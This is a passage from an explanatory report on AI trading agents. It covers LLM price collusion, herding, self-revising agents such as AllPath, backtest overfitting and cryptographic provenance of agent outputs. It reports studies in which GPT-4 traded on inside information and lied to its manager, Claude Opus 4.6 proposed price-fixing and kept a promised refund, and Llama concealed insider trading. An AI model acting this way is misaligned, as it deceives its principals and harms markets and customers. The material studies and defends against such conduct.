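|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals and information weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

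Models from different developers don't reliably undercut one another either. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets of four sellers on the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. When all four sellers used the same developer's model, they captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly with Claude, 72% with Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. GPT sellers captured none of it because their prices drifted too high even for a monopolist. Markets that mixed developers were on average about as collusive as single-developer markets, and only the market with one seller from each developer was significantly less collusive. Gemini tended to raise prices in mixed markets but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, whose prices were a few cents lower.

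High prices alone don't show that agents would punish a rival for undercutting them. To test this, Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to deviate, and compared its rival's next moves in the two versions. They trained one small model against a rival that always copied its last price, and another against a rival that kept undercutting it. When paired with a copy of itself, each model charged about twice its cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. When one copy of the first model cut its price by 10%, the other didn't respond and the cut was profitable. The second model matched the cut in full, and the cut lost money. Although their prices and profits were almost the same, the first model had learned to avoid punishment and the second to punish. The punishment worked in only four of nine training runs and didn't deter cuts of 5% or less.

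Other results looked like collusion but came from habit. One small trading model, trained against copies of itself, learned to order a quantity equal to the asset value given in its prompt. In one market this earned as much as a cartel would, but the model traded the same way when it had no rival. Among untrained models setting prices, only GPT-5.2 punished rivals for cheating, and just two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices. No untrained trading model punished cheating unless the researchers told it to.

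Open communication makes collusion easier. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) used language models as buyers and sellers in the kind of auction that Vernon Smith had run with students. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other. They colluded sooner when the researchers pressed them for profit, and less under oversight. In a competitive version of Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed fixed prices to its rivals and welcomed the result. A stated plan followed by matching prices is much better evidence of a goal than high prices alone.

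### An agent that hid why it traded

The best-known case of a trading agent deceiving its principal comes from Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) of Apollo Research, a safety research group. *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* describes a simulation in which GPT-4 managed a share portfolio for an invented firm. The model could look up prices, trade, and reason in private notes. Its manager wrote that the firm was struggling and needed better results, a colleague forecast a poor market, and the model searched for promising trades but found none. Then another employee passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. The model had been told that management disapproved of trading on inside information.

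GPT-4 made the trade in about three-quarters of the runs. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, but about nine times in ten its report to the manager gave some other reason for the trade, such as market trends. When the manager asked directly whether it had known of the merger, it usually kept up the lie.

The researchers then changed one feature at a time. Without the private notes, the model still traded on the tip and hid it, so the deception didn't depend on writing out a plan. Less pressure, a higher stated risk of being caught, and instructions against breaking the law each made the trade less common, but the instructions didn't eliminate it.

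This pattern is fairly consistent with the agent having a goal. The lie protects the agent from a consequence, and the trading became rarer as that consequence became more likely. But GPT-4 had learned from a great deal of writing about people, including stories of traders under pressure, and it might respond to the risk of detection in the same way if it were only writing a plausible continuation of such a story. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but the manager received a false report in either case.

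GPT-4 is an old model, and its rates can't be used to predict a current agent's, but other models have behaved similarly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, found that Llama 3.3 70B also concealed insider trading in a version of this test. They trained a simple detector on the model's internal activity and set it so that it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations. It caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers across several tests, which the researchers still considered too weak for a robust defence. In the vending-machine simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, reasoning that every dollar counted.

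An agent's writing can also make it look more scheming than it is. In Tran and Yu's pricing game, GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and it did retaliate. Open models mentioned them in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. If the agent with $1 million tells its principal that it left the ETH pool because volatility rose, price data can confirm that volatility rose but not that this was why the agent left.

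### Agents that make the same mistake

Independent errors tend to cancel. Suppose 1,000 agents each estimate an asset's value with a typical error of 10%. If their errors are unrelated, the average estimate is off by only about 0.3%. For n agents whose individual errors have standard deviation σ and correlation c with one another, the error of the average is

σ√(c + (1 − c)/n)

With a correlation of 0.2, it rises to 4.5%, and adding more agents barely reduces it. Hadfield and Koh similarly note that when AI agents shop for people, prices can stay accurate despite the agents' mistakes if each agent is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Agents built on one model may not make independent mistakes because, given the same headline, the same weights can produce the same trade, even if the agents don't imitate one another or know that the others exist.

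The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, examined this risk in April 2025 in *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system*. It warned that widespread use of similar models or data could lead firms to take similar positions and then sell together under stress. It also raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

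A year later, in April 2026, the committee said the system "has not yet adopted more advanced forms of AI" in a way that would pose systemic risk, but that the risks were "likely to increase, potentially rapidly", according to CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*. A hydrologist with no trading experience wrote the commentary after using an AI coding tool to build an agent that trades around the clock. He objects that the committee looks at regulated firms and misses people like him. He also imagines thousands of agents reading an ambiguous national budget as bad news and selling the country's bonds within minutes. The mechanism is sound, but the commentary does not measure how closely such agents' trades match.

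Different models can trade very differently when given the same prompt. In Tran and Yu's simulated market with little random trading, Qwen3-8B traded far more than competing traders should, GPT-5.5 traded close to the competitive amount, and GPT-5.4-nano traded even less than a cartel would. The six models in Alpha Arena also received the same instructions and ended with very different results. Copies of one model can differ too. When Tran and Yu sent OpenAI's models identical requests with the same random seed, the answers agreed only 23% to 45% of the time.

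In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), economists at the US Federal Reserve, repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models relied mainly on their own information and followed the crowd less than people had. But guidance to maximise profit could induce them to herd when following others was the profitable choice. A mandate to maximise returns is similar to that guidance.

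Differences in trade size can also hide an error that models share. When Tran and Yu's market can absorb twice as much, a trader should double its order, but models that didn't reason step by step raised theirs by only about 2% to 27%. If liquidity suddenly halved, these models would hardly cut their orders, so all of them would trade too much just when the market could absorb less. They would do this without having a goal of following each other. On present evidence, agents running on different models provide some protection against herding, but less than their different profits suggest. The protection in a real market depends on how many agents share each model, and the commentary calls for AI companies to disclose how much customers use their models for trading.

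### Why safe agents can make an unsafe market

Suppose ten agents each hold 50 ETH and must never lose more than 10% of their peak value. Each sells everything once ETH has fallen by 5%, into a constant-product pool that then holds 1,000 ETH. An auditor tests one agent and finds that it sells at an average of 4.8% below the pool's price. Its total loss is 9.5%, so it passes, and the other nine pass the same test.

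If all ten sell before arbitrageurs can restore the price, they sell 500 ETH at an average of 33% below the pool's starting price, and their average loss from the peak is 37%. The first to sell still loses only 9.5%, while the last loses 56%. No agent has malfunctioned, because the auditor showed only that each agent stays within its cap if the others don't sell. The agents' own rules make the others sell, so that condition is false for nearly all of them. The firms that paused their programs in the 2010 flash crash had run into the same problem.

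A market can also have cartel-like prices when none of its agents would punish a cheat, as Tran and Yu's habit-driven traders show. An auditor who inspects agents one at a time can therefore miss a harm that appears only when they trade together, or can infer from the market's behavior a plan that no agent has.

Guarantees can be added together if they limit an agent's own actions whatever anyone else does. If code stops each of the ten agents from selling more than 5 ETH an hour, together they can't sell more than 50 ETH in that hour, and their own selling can't bring the average price they receive more than 4.8% below the pool's. But an agent that needs ten hours to sell is more likely to breach its own 10% cap if the price keeps falling, so a rule that protects the market can leave each principal less protected. Whoever sets the hourly limit also has to know how many agents there are,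 and nobody counts the ones people build at home.

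## Trading agents that revise themselves

If an auditor tests how an agent sells in a falling market and the agent rewrites its rules overnight, the result may no longer apply. Self-revision is a change that an agent makes to its own strategy, memory, code or model. Xia and colleagues count only changes that last from one decision to the next, so an agent that reconsiders an order before sending it does not count as revising itself.

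### Five levels of change

The deeper a change goes, the more a checker has to examine again. The agent with $1 million in two pools could change at any of five levels:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Each week the agent re-estimates ETH's volatility and puts the new number into the same formula |
| A policy that learns while trading | Each profit or loss makes the agent more or less likely to choose that pool again |
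| Written rules or memory | The agent notes that it left the ETH pool too late and lowers its exit threshold |
| The strategy, through automated search | A program writes and backtests 1,000 allocation rules, and the agent adopts the best |
| The agent's own code or model | The agent edits the software that runs it, or retrains its language model on past trades |

Refitting parameters is routine. Hummingbot's trading software, for example, can recalculate the caution parameter in its market-making rule without changing the rule. An auditor can check the rule once and test it over the range of values it might receive.

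The Q-learning traders in Dou and colleagues' simulated market learned so slowly while trading that learning the same way with real money would mean a great many expensive mistakes. It is more practical to train a program in a simulator and stop its learning before it trades, as Spooner and colleagues did with their market makers.

Agents built on language models can revise themselves in plain language. *EvolveTrade* (2026) points out that an agent with a fixed prompt applies the same analysis to a 9.8% fall in April 2025 as to a steady rise that September. The paper's agent rewrites its written policy between trading days, based on its trades and their results. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes simulated stock markets in which language-model traders build a library of strategies in a similar way. An auditor can read these changes, but the text doesn't determine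 what the model will do.

Automated search replaces all or large parts of a strategy. *R&D-Agent-Quant* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proposes a hypothesis about what predicts returns, writes code for it, runs a backtest and uses the result to choose what to try next. It looks for factors (measurable features of a share that may help predict its return) and for models that combine them. In backtests it earned up to twice the annual return of standard factor collections while using 70% fewer factors. *QuantEvolve* (2025) argues that such systems mostly find factors and leave out position sizes, execution and risk management, so it uses evolutionary search to find complete strategies.

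Changes to the model itself are the hardest to inspect. In *Trading-R1*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 100,000 samples of financial data covering 14 shares and funds over 18 months. The model learned first to structure an analysis, then to support its claims with quotations from the data, and finally to choose a rating from "strong sell" to "strong buy". In the final stage, its reward depended on later price moves, adjusted for volatility. But the researchers chose the data and ran the training, so the model did not revise itself. *AlphaDiverse* (2026) comes a little closer, because it trains models on records of research by a team of agents and then uses them in that team. Outside trading, *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes SICA, a coding agent that edits its own code and improves its benchmark results. If a trading agent edited its own code,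 the version its operator had declared would no longer describe it.

Refitting is the only one of these methods that public evidence shows in ordinary use with real money. Xia and colleagues describe self-reflection, memory consolidation and similar methods as experimental in trading. Firms may be doing more in private.

### Growth in capital and growth in ability

An account can earn more dollars every year without its agent getting any better. If the agent earns 4% a year on $1 million and reinvests the profit, the account reaches $1.48 million after ten years. The annual profit rises from $40,000 to about $57,000, but the agent may be following the same rule as on the first day. To show that it had improved, the agent would have to earn a higher return on the same capital at the same risk.

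An agent's percentage return can fall even as it gets better at choosing pools, because it has more money to place. A larger deposit spreads a pool's fees over more capital. In the ETH pool described earlier, a new deposit of $100,000 would net 3.8% a year, but one of $3 million would net nothing.

Profit can also pay for better data or a stronger model, which may make the agent more capable. A principal can test whether it has by giving the agent the same sum to manage before and after the upgrade.

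### AllPath's strategy files and nightly review

*AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) gives the most detailed description of a trading agent that edits its own rules. This is Zhang's personal agent, also called AllPath, which has run since August 2026. It trades US shares and options in one account, with simulated money at live market prices. A second account mirrors the operator's real holdings but can't send orders to a broker.

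Each strategy is a text file containing a thesis, which explains why to hold the position, and rules, which set the conditions for buying and selling. The file also has an authorisation level, which determines whether a rule only notifies the operator, queues an order for approval, or trades automatically. A status field determines whether the system monitors the strategy. Ordinary code, not the language model, compares the rules with market prices every 15 to 60 minutes, so the model influences the automatic trades only by changing the files.

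After the market closes, the model reviews the day. It starts from a code-generated summary of the day's trades, positions and strategy files. It can then take up to 12 steps to look up more information before it writes a report. It can't place orders or approve anything, and it can change a strategy only by submitting a proposal.

Code applies a proposal only if it passes three checks:

- The current file must match, byte for byte, the one the agent worked from. During development, a reviewer had found that approving an outdated proposal could silently undo a tighter stop-loss (a rule to sell when the price falls to a set level).
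- The version number must increase.
- Only the thesis and the rules may differ.

The last check lets the agent move a stop-loss but prevents it from giving itself permission to trade without approval or switching off a strategy's monitoring.

These frozen fields don't cover every limit on risk. The rules, which the agent may edit, can include limits on how much of the account a position takes up. One proposal to raise such limits passed every check before the operator vetoed it. Separate caps on the size and number of orders, which only a person can change, still applied. The agent also revised itself without human approval throughout the study, because its nightly review can write to its memory. By the end, the simulated account had 141 lessons, 37 notes on stocks and 36 on strategies, all written by the agent and available to its later sessions.

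### Six proposals with approval, then 56 without

From 11 to 27 August, the nightly review produced six proposals, and each waited for the operator's decision. The operator approved four and vetoed two. The median wait was 8.8 hours.

The agent's first proposal corrected a serious mistake in the principal's own instructions that the three checks could not have found. A strategy for Nvidia shares was supposed to stop buying once the position reached a certain percentage of the account. One rule allowed purchases while the position's weight was below 12, meaning 12%. But the system recorded weights as decimals, so a 12% position had a weight of 0.12, and the rule would have allowed buying until the position reached 1,200% of the account. The agent noticed that the limits didn't match the file's target weight of 0.2 and proposed limits of 0.16 and 0.2.

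Both vetoes concerned chip makers whose shares had risen too far above the agent's planned purchase prices for the purchases to happen. The agent proposed buying near the current price, but the operator thought the industry was cyclical and preferred to wait for prices to come back down. Code can't settle a disagreement like that, and because Zhang doesn't report returns, readers can't tell whether the agent or the operator was right.

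From the evening of 27 August to 2 October, proposals from the nightly review took effect within about two minutes if they passed the checks, and all 56 passed. Every proposal rewrote a thesis, 49 edited existing rules, and 16 added a total of 19 new rules. The agent moved four stop-losses closer to the market price and five further away, so it wasn't steadily loosening its own limits.

The operator later removed 11 of the 19 added rules, after a median of eight days. In the largest case, the agent added an option-selling rule to four strategies at once on 31 August, and the operator removed it from all four on 8 September. These removals went through the chat channel, where changes still needed approval. Of the 57 proposals made there in the same weeks, the operator approved 53 and rejected one, and newer versions replaced the other three.

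The checks rejected nothing because they test a proposal's form, so the 56 acceptances don't show that the changes were good. The removals don't prove that the rules were bad either, since the operator may have been reorganising a strategy for other reasons. Zhang concludes that oversight was delayed rather than eliminated. That is fair, but eight days is a long time for an unwanted rule to be able to trade, and removing the rule would not reverse any trades it had already made.

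### What only the operator noticed

Several failures passed every check, and the operator found them by hand. Four live strategies stayed in draft status for days. Nothing was monitoring their stop-losses, but every page displayed them as normal. In another case, AllPath displayed the time of a trade as 4:27 p.m. on a Monday, which was the time of the order. The trade took place at 9:34 the next morning.

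The third failure happened while the agent was revising itself without approval. The broker's system replied to some orders with a success code but no order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted and used up five one-time rules on trades that never happened. The operator found this by reading the journal. AllPath now treats a missing order number as an error, and it puts a permanent "not monitored" label on inactive strategies.

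The nightly review began each evening from the system's own records, so a false record could also have led it to a bad revision.

The study covers one agent over 7.5 weeks, and its only operator built the system and co-wrote the paper. A person might approve proposals more carefully, or more nervously, with real money at stake. The two periods came one after the other in different markets, so comparing them can't establish which arrangement is safer, and Zhang doesn't claim it does. AllPath has a trigger that restores human approval after a large enough fall from the account's peak. It never fired, so nobody knows whether it would act soon enough to help.

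### The best of 1,000 useless strategies

None of this shows whether the revisions made AllPath a better trader. Comparing what the old and new rules would have earned on past prices becomes misleading once an agent has tried many rules, because the best result is partly due to luck.

The usual score for comparing strategies is the Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free return) / standard deviation of returns

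The risk-free return is what a very safe investment, such as a government note, would have paid. A strategy that beats it by 10 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 20%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Analysts who start from daily returns multiply the daily Sharpe ratio by the square root of about 252, the number of trading days in a year.

A strategy with no edge has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Measured over one year, though, its ratio varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1. About one such strategy in 740 will score above 3, so a search through 1,000 of them will probably find at least one. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the expected best score among N independent strategies:

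E[best of N] ≈ (1 − γ)Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γZ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

Here Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. For N = 1,000, the formula gives 0.423 × 3.09 + 0.577 × 3.38, or 3.26. The exact value is about 3.24.

That is a higher ratio than almost any real strategy has. In *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, Pav (2026) expects true annual Sharpe ratios to be not much larger than about 2.5. Even ten attempts produce an expected best ratio of 1.57.

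A longer history helps because the effect of luck is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of years. Over five years, the expected best Sharpe ratio among 1,000 useless strategies falls to about 1.45. But Bailey and colleagues calculate that even with five years of data, the expected best reaches 1 after only 45 attempts. An agent that backtested one new rule after each trading day would make 45 attempts in about nine weeks.

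### Correcting for the search

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this result into a test. A strategy has to beat the best score that luck would be expected to produce, instead of beating zero:

SR₀ = √V × E[best of N]

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials. The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) then measures how far the chosen strategy's ratio, SR, exceeds this hurdle:

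DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + ¼(γ₄ − 1)SR²) )

T is the number of returns, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the returns are daily, SR and SR₀ must be daily too. The denominator adjusts for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. Skewness, γ₃, is negative when the extreme returns are mostly losses, and kurtosis, γ₄, rises as extreme returns become more common. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both make a high Sharpe ratio less trustworthy.

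Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.5 over 252 trading days, and its returns are normally distributed. The result is 99.97% if it was the only strategy tried, but about 59% if it was the best of 1,000 independent attempts with no edge on average, which is below the usual 95% standard.

The test's formula gives the probability that a strategy whose true ratio equalled the hurdle would have scored lower than the tested strategy did. *Finance Is Not Excused* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2021), a paper by the test's inventors, describes this result a little loosely as the probability that the strategy's true average return is positive. The chance that the strategy really works also depends on how many of the candidates do.

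The correction requires an accurate count of the attempts. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) recorded 545 trials and tested its strategies on 139 days. The hurdle was a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 a year, and none of its strategies came close. *VST* (2026) reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for the best 20 of 852 portfolios found by agents. It could not apply the full correction because it had stored each portfolio's Sharpe ratio but not the underlying returns. A principal checking a self-revising agent should therefore require it to save the daily returns of every attempt, including the failures.

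The correction also assumes that the attempts are independent. A thousand small variations on one rule behave like far fewer strategies, so counting all of them sets the hurdle too high. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent attempts from how similar the attempts are to one another. Using a language model can set the hurdle too low, because its training data may describe strategies that other people had already selected using the same past prices, and the count won't include those earlier attempts.

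The deflated ratio tests whether a strategy beat luck, but a principal may also want to know how good the strategy is. Subtracting the expected luck from the best score is too harsh if some candidates really are better than others. Pav compared several alternatives in simulations, and one called James–Stein shrinkage usually did best:

estimate = average + s × (best − average)

The factor s is roughly 1 minus the share of the variation between candidates that comes from chance. Suppose the true ratios of 1,000 strategies average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. Over one year, chance raises the variance of the measured ratios from 0.25 to 1.25, so s is 1 − 1/1.25, or 0.2. The best measured ratio will be about 3.6. Shrinkage gives an estimated true ratio of about 0.7, which is right on average in this example, while subtracting the expected luck gives only 0.4. Shrinkage works less well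 when the candidates form two groups, one good and one bad.

### Keeping test data away from the agent

Researchers can also hold back some data until the search is over. *AQuA* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with two systems that search for factors and for prediction models. It calls the search recursive self-improvement in a limited sense, because results from earlier experiments guide later proposals but the language model and the program that scores the proposals never change.

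Guo and colleagues designed AQuA around the risk that an agent writing its own code might accidentally let a strategy use future prices. The strategy would score very well, the agent would record it as a success, and later proposals would build on the mistake. AQuA's agents therefore can't write arbitrary code. When searching for factors, they can only combine approved operations that read present or past data, so no combination can use future data. The agents see scores from one validation period, and the researchers test the finished design once on a separate period.

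For US shares that final period was 2021 to 2025, and the resulting strategy had a Sharpe ratio of up to 2.5. The ratio was about 2.0 in a stricter version that set every parameter using only data from before each test segment. A single strategy with no edge would almost never reach 2.0 over five years, so this is much stronger evidence than a winning backtest. The cryptocurrency result is weaker evidence because it comes from the validation data that guided the search.

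Sealing the data can't remove what the language model already remembers about the test years. The results can also depend on the backtesting software. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) finds that the same strategy can show materially different Sharpe ratios in different programs, even if it passes every correction for repeated attempts.

Held-back data also stops being an independent test once an agent or its developer uses the result to decide what to try next, because the data then influences the search for a strategy. An agent that revises itself every night would need a new test period for each revision, and would eventually run out of past data and have to wait for new data.

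### Profits that fade

A real edge may disappear as others find it. If one agent discovers that a share tends to rise on Tuesdays, it can profit by buying on Monday. When enough others do the same, their buying pushes up Monday's price until there is little left to gain.

Bailey and López de Prado agree that real discoveries are mostly short-lived, but they think a strategy that fails after publication was more likely a false discovery from the start than a real one eroded by such crowding. They cite a study of exchange-traded funds launched in the United States between 1993 and 2014. The funds' strategies had beaten their benchmarks by about 5% a year in backtests, but by about 0% after launch. A crowded strategy should make money at first and fade as more capital arrives, while a false one should have no edge from the first day of new data.

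Choosing the best past performer can even be worse than choosing at random. Bailey and colleagues generated random price paths and adjusted them so that all had the same average change over the full period. The paths that did best in the first half then did worst in the second, because their early gains had to be offset. Real prices are less constrained, but some tend to return to an earlier level. In such a market, an agent that keeps switching to whichever rule has recently earned the most may adopt each one just as it begins to lose.

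If a self-revising agent's return falls after a revision, the new rule could be worse, competitors could have caught up or the market could have changed. *OOM-RL II* (2026) discusses an agent-built trading system that keeps changing while its results come in, so it is also hard to tell which version produced them. Checking that each update improves results is an open problem according to *Vibe-Trading* (2026), which calls for matched experiments under changing market conditions.

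One such experiment would keep the old version running with simulated money beside the new one. If both do poorly, the revision probably isn't the cause. Comparing the two also removes most of the effect of market movements they share. Suppose the new version is better by two percentage points a year, and the difference between the two versions' annual returns has a standard deviation of five points. By the formula used earlier for trading contests, the difference would take about 25 years to reach two standard errors. AllPath's agent made 56 revisions in five weeks. A principal who wants evidence from returns would have to let it revise itself far less often, or accept only changes with effects large enough to show up quickly.

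## Proving which agent made a trade

Comparing an agent's old and new versions is pointless if somebody else made the trades. The host can swap the model or trade by hand. It can also feed the agent false prices, and the account's record would not show this.

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain. Its example is a project called raiba ai. In 2024, two users of the social network X posted what they presented as evidence that a developer had written some of the AI's messages. Posts on X are weak evidence, and these concern messages, not trades. But operators often have the opportunity to impersonate their agents. Of the seven platforms for "autonomous" agents that the paper examined, four left the operator in full control of the agent and the other three offered partial protection at best.

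A provenance proof is evidence that an output came from a declared model and configuration. VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) is a framework for producing such proofs. Its threat model is a host that will lie whenever the lie would go undetected.

### The trace and the identity document

In VET, an agent consists of a core and a set of tools. The core is a language model that reads everything that has happened so far, writes text and requests tools. The tools are outside services or local programs, such as a price feed. An execution trace records what the core wrote at each step, which tools it called, what it sent them and what they returned. An output is authentic if it appears in a trace from a real run of the agent, rather than in a plausible trace that somebody composed afterwards.

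The host produces a proof for each output, and a checker runs a program that accepts or rejects the proof. The scheme is complete if the checker always accepts honest proofs. It is sound if a host with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting the checker to accept a false output. For example, if the agent with $1 million decides to stay in the ETH pool, soundness means the host can't make an order to withdraw look like the agent's decision.

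The checker also needs to know what the agent is supposed to be. An Agent Identity Document lists the model and each tool, together with the means of checking them. The entry for a model gives its exact version, its web address, fingerprints of the code that writes requests and reads replies, and the public key for verifying the proof. The agent's identifier is

ID = Hash(identity document)

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing one character of the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. A checker who knows the ID can therefore detect an altered document.

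If two people run the same configuration, their agents have the same ID, so the ID can't prove whom an agent acts for. A principal would need separate evidence of that, such as a signature from a key that only the principal holds.

Grigor and colleagues prove that if the proof of every component is complete and sound, so is the combined proof. The argument for soundness goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose the checker accepts an order that the agent never produced.
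2. The checker has already confirmed that the pieces fit together, so that the tools' replies appear in what the model read and the order appears in what the model wrote.
3. The falsehood must therefore lie inside one of the pieces, and the host must have forged that piece's proof.
4. Forging any one proof is almost impossible, and a trace contains a limited number of them.

If a trace has 100 proofs and the host can forge each with a chance of one in a trillion, the chance of forging at least one is at most one in 10 billion. But the theorem covers only hosts who can't break any of the component proofs. A host who can bribe whoever vouches for the model's replies defeats the whole scheme, however good the proof of the price feed is.

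### One trade by VeriTrade

Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent, VeriTrade, to try this out. It uses Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and trades on the blockchain exchange CoW Swap. A trade begins when the agent's code gets prices from the website CoinGecko and a measure of sentiment from the prediction market Polymarket.

Both requests go through a relay program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor that can attest which code it ran. The relay forwards each request and signs a record of the reply. Grigor and colleagues call this arrangement a TEE proxy. The host could still withhold the prices, but it couldn't change them without invalidating the signature.

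The agent's code then puts the replies into a prompt and sends it to Anthropic. An ordinary encrypted connection would not let a checker confirm that the response came from Anthropic, because both ends share the keys that authenticate each message. The host could write a fake response and authenticate it with its own copy of the keys.

A Web Proof prevents this by splitting the secret for the host's side of the connection between the host and an outside notary, so neither can complete the session alone. Only the host can read the messages, but the notary signs a commitment to them, which stops the host from altering them later. The host can then show a checker the model's decision without revealing its password for Anthropic's service.

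Finally, the code extracts the trade from Claude's reply and submits it to CoW Swap with the collected proofs. Anyone can check that the notary's signature is valid, that the session was with Anthropic's server, that the request follows the declared template and that the trade matches the reply.

A decision took 5.8 seconds on average over 20 runs. It took 4.2 seconds when the researchers also sent the request to Claude through a TEE proxy, but that proxy handles the password and the prompt in readable form. They judged the added secrecy worth the extra 1.6 seconds. Either delay is acceptable for an agent that moves deposits between pools a few times a day, but far too long for one that competes with arbitrage bots.

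Notarizing a request takes longer as the conversation grows because each request sends the whole history again. A short request to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds without a notary and 2.5 seconds with one. By the 32nd message, a notarized request took 6.6 seconds. With Mistral's 3B, a faster model, the 32nd message took nearly eight times as long as a direct request. Grigor and colleagues describe the overhead as typically below three times, which fits short exchanges better than long ones.

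The public notary used in the tests accepted only 4 kilobytes of outgoing data per session, or about 700 words, so the tests also used self-hosted notaries with a 64-kilobyte limit. A host who runs the notary can sign anything, so a checker has to find out who holds the notary's key. Putting the notary inside a TEE reduces this risk, but it made a 32-message session 12% slower.

A host who holds the key to the trading account can send an order without a proof. Somebody watching the account would see that the trade lacked a valid proof, but only after it had happened. Preventing such a trade requires limits on the account itself.

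### Checking the model behind the server

VeriTrade's proof establishes what Anthropic's server replied. VET assumes that the server ran the model named in the request. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that a routing service could secretly substitute another model to save money, or an attacker could tamper with the text on its way to the user. Good answers don't rule out a substitution, since a cheaper model can also give them.

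One remedy is to run the whole model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of the processor. The processor hashes the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. Recent hardware can do this for large language models, and Grigor and colleagues report a slowdown of at most about 1.3 times. Anyone checking the signature has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the TEE's design. Researchers have repeatedly broken such hardware, in some cases extracting the signing keys. The method suits operators who run an open model better than customers of Anthropic or OpenAI, because only those companies can install their models in a TEE.

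Several parties could instead run the same computation and compare answers. A committee of seven has to run it seven times, and the result is reliable if enough of its members are honest. But Tran and Yu found that language models often give different answers to identical requests, even with the same random seed, which makes the answers hard to compare. Prices also change between runs, so the committee must first agree on the inputs, and every member sees them.

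*TOPLOC* (2025) does not require identical answers. The provider records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity, and a checker computes its own fingerprint from the same model and tests whether the two are close enough. This tolerates small numerical differences, but the evidence is statistical, and the checker needs the model's weights (the numbers set during training).

Re-execution on challenge takes less computation in normal use. *AZR* (Virani, 2026) explains how it works on blockchains. The operator posts a result and a commitment to every intermediate state of the computation. If a challenger disagrees, the two sides compare their states at the halfway point. If those states match, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. They keep halving the disputed part until a single instruction remains, and the blockchain then runs that instruction. A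 computation of a trillion steps needs about 40 rounds.

At least one honest challenger must be able to rerun the model and must stay alert for the whole challenge period, which lasts seven days on one widely used network. A swap is final long before the period ends, so the operator has to put up a deposit that it loses if a challenge succeeds. If a false trade would gain the operator $5,000 and the deposit is $20,000, cheating is profitable on average when the chance of a successful challenge is below 20% (5,000 divided by 25,000).

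Virani proposes choosing the verification method by the money at stake, the exposure to attack and the sensitivity of the data. A principal might accept a weaker check when the agent leaves its deposits where they are, but require a strong one before it moves $400,000. The risk score is the weak point, because a host who can make a dangerous request look routine gets the weaker check.

### How to prove a model's answer

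A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true, and it reveals nothing else. Here, the statement is that a computation was done correctly. Developers applied this idea to trading before language-model agents began to trade. In the early 2020s, the startup Modulus Labs built RockyBot, which traded ETH against USDC using a neural network, tiny by the standards of language models, to predict the price. The network ran on StarkNet, a blockchain system that proves its computations cryptographically, so nobody had to trust the developers' computer.

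For a language model, the statement to prove is

y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the reply, W the model's weights, x the prompt and r a random seed that the provider did not choose. The provider first publishes a commitment to W, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without listing them. It then attaches to each reply a proof that these weights, this prompt and this seed produce y.

A checker can verify a huge calculation without redoing it by testing it at random. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). Suppose a provider claims that AB = C, where

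- A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4)
- B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 2)
- C has rows (4, 4) and (10, 9)

The last entry of C should be 8. The checker picks a random vector, such as (3, 5), multiplies B by it, then multiplies A by the result, which gives (32, 70). Multiplying the claimed C by the same vector gives (32, 75), so the claim is false. If the checker picks each number from about two billion values, it would miss this error only if the vector's second number were zero. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the test takes 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion.

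Practical systems use more elaborate versions of this idea because the checker usually doesn't hold the matrices. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that reduces the whole computation to claims about a few values at random points. The provider then proves that those values are consistent with what it committed to.

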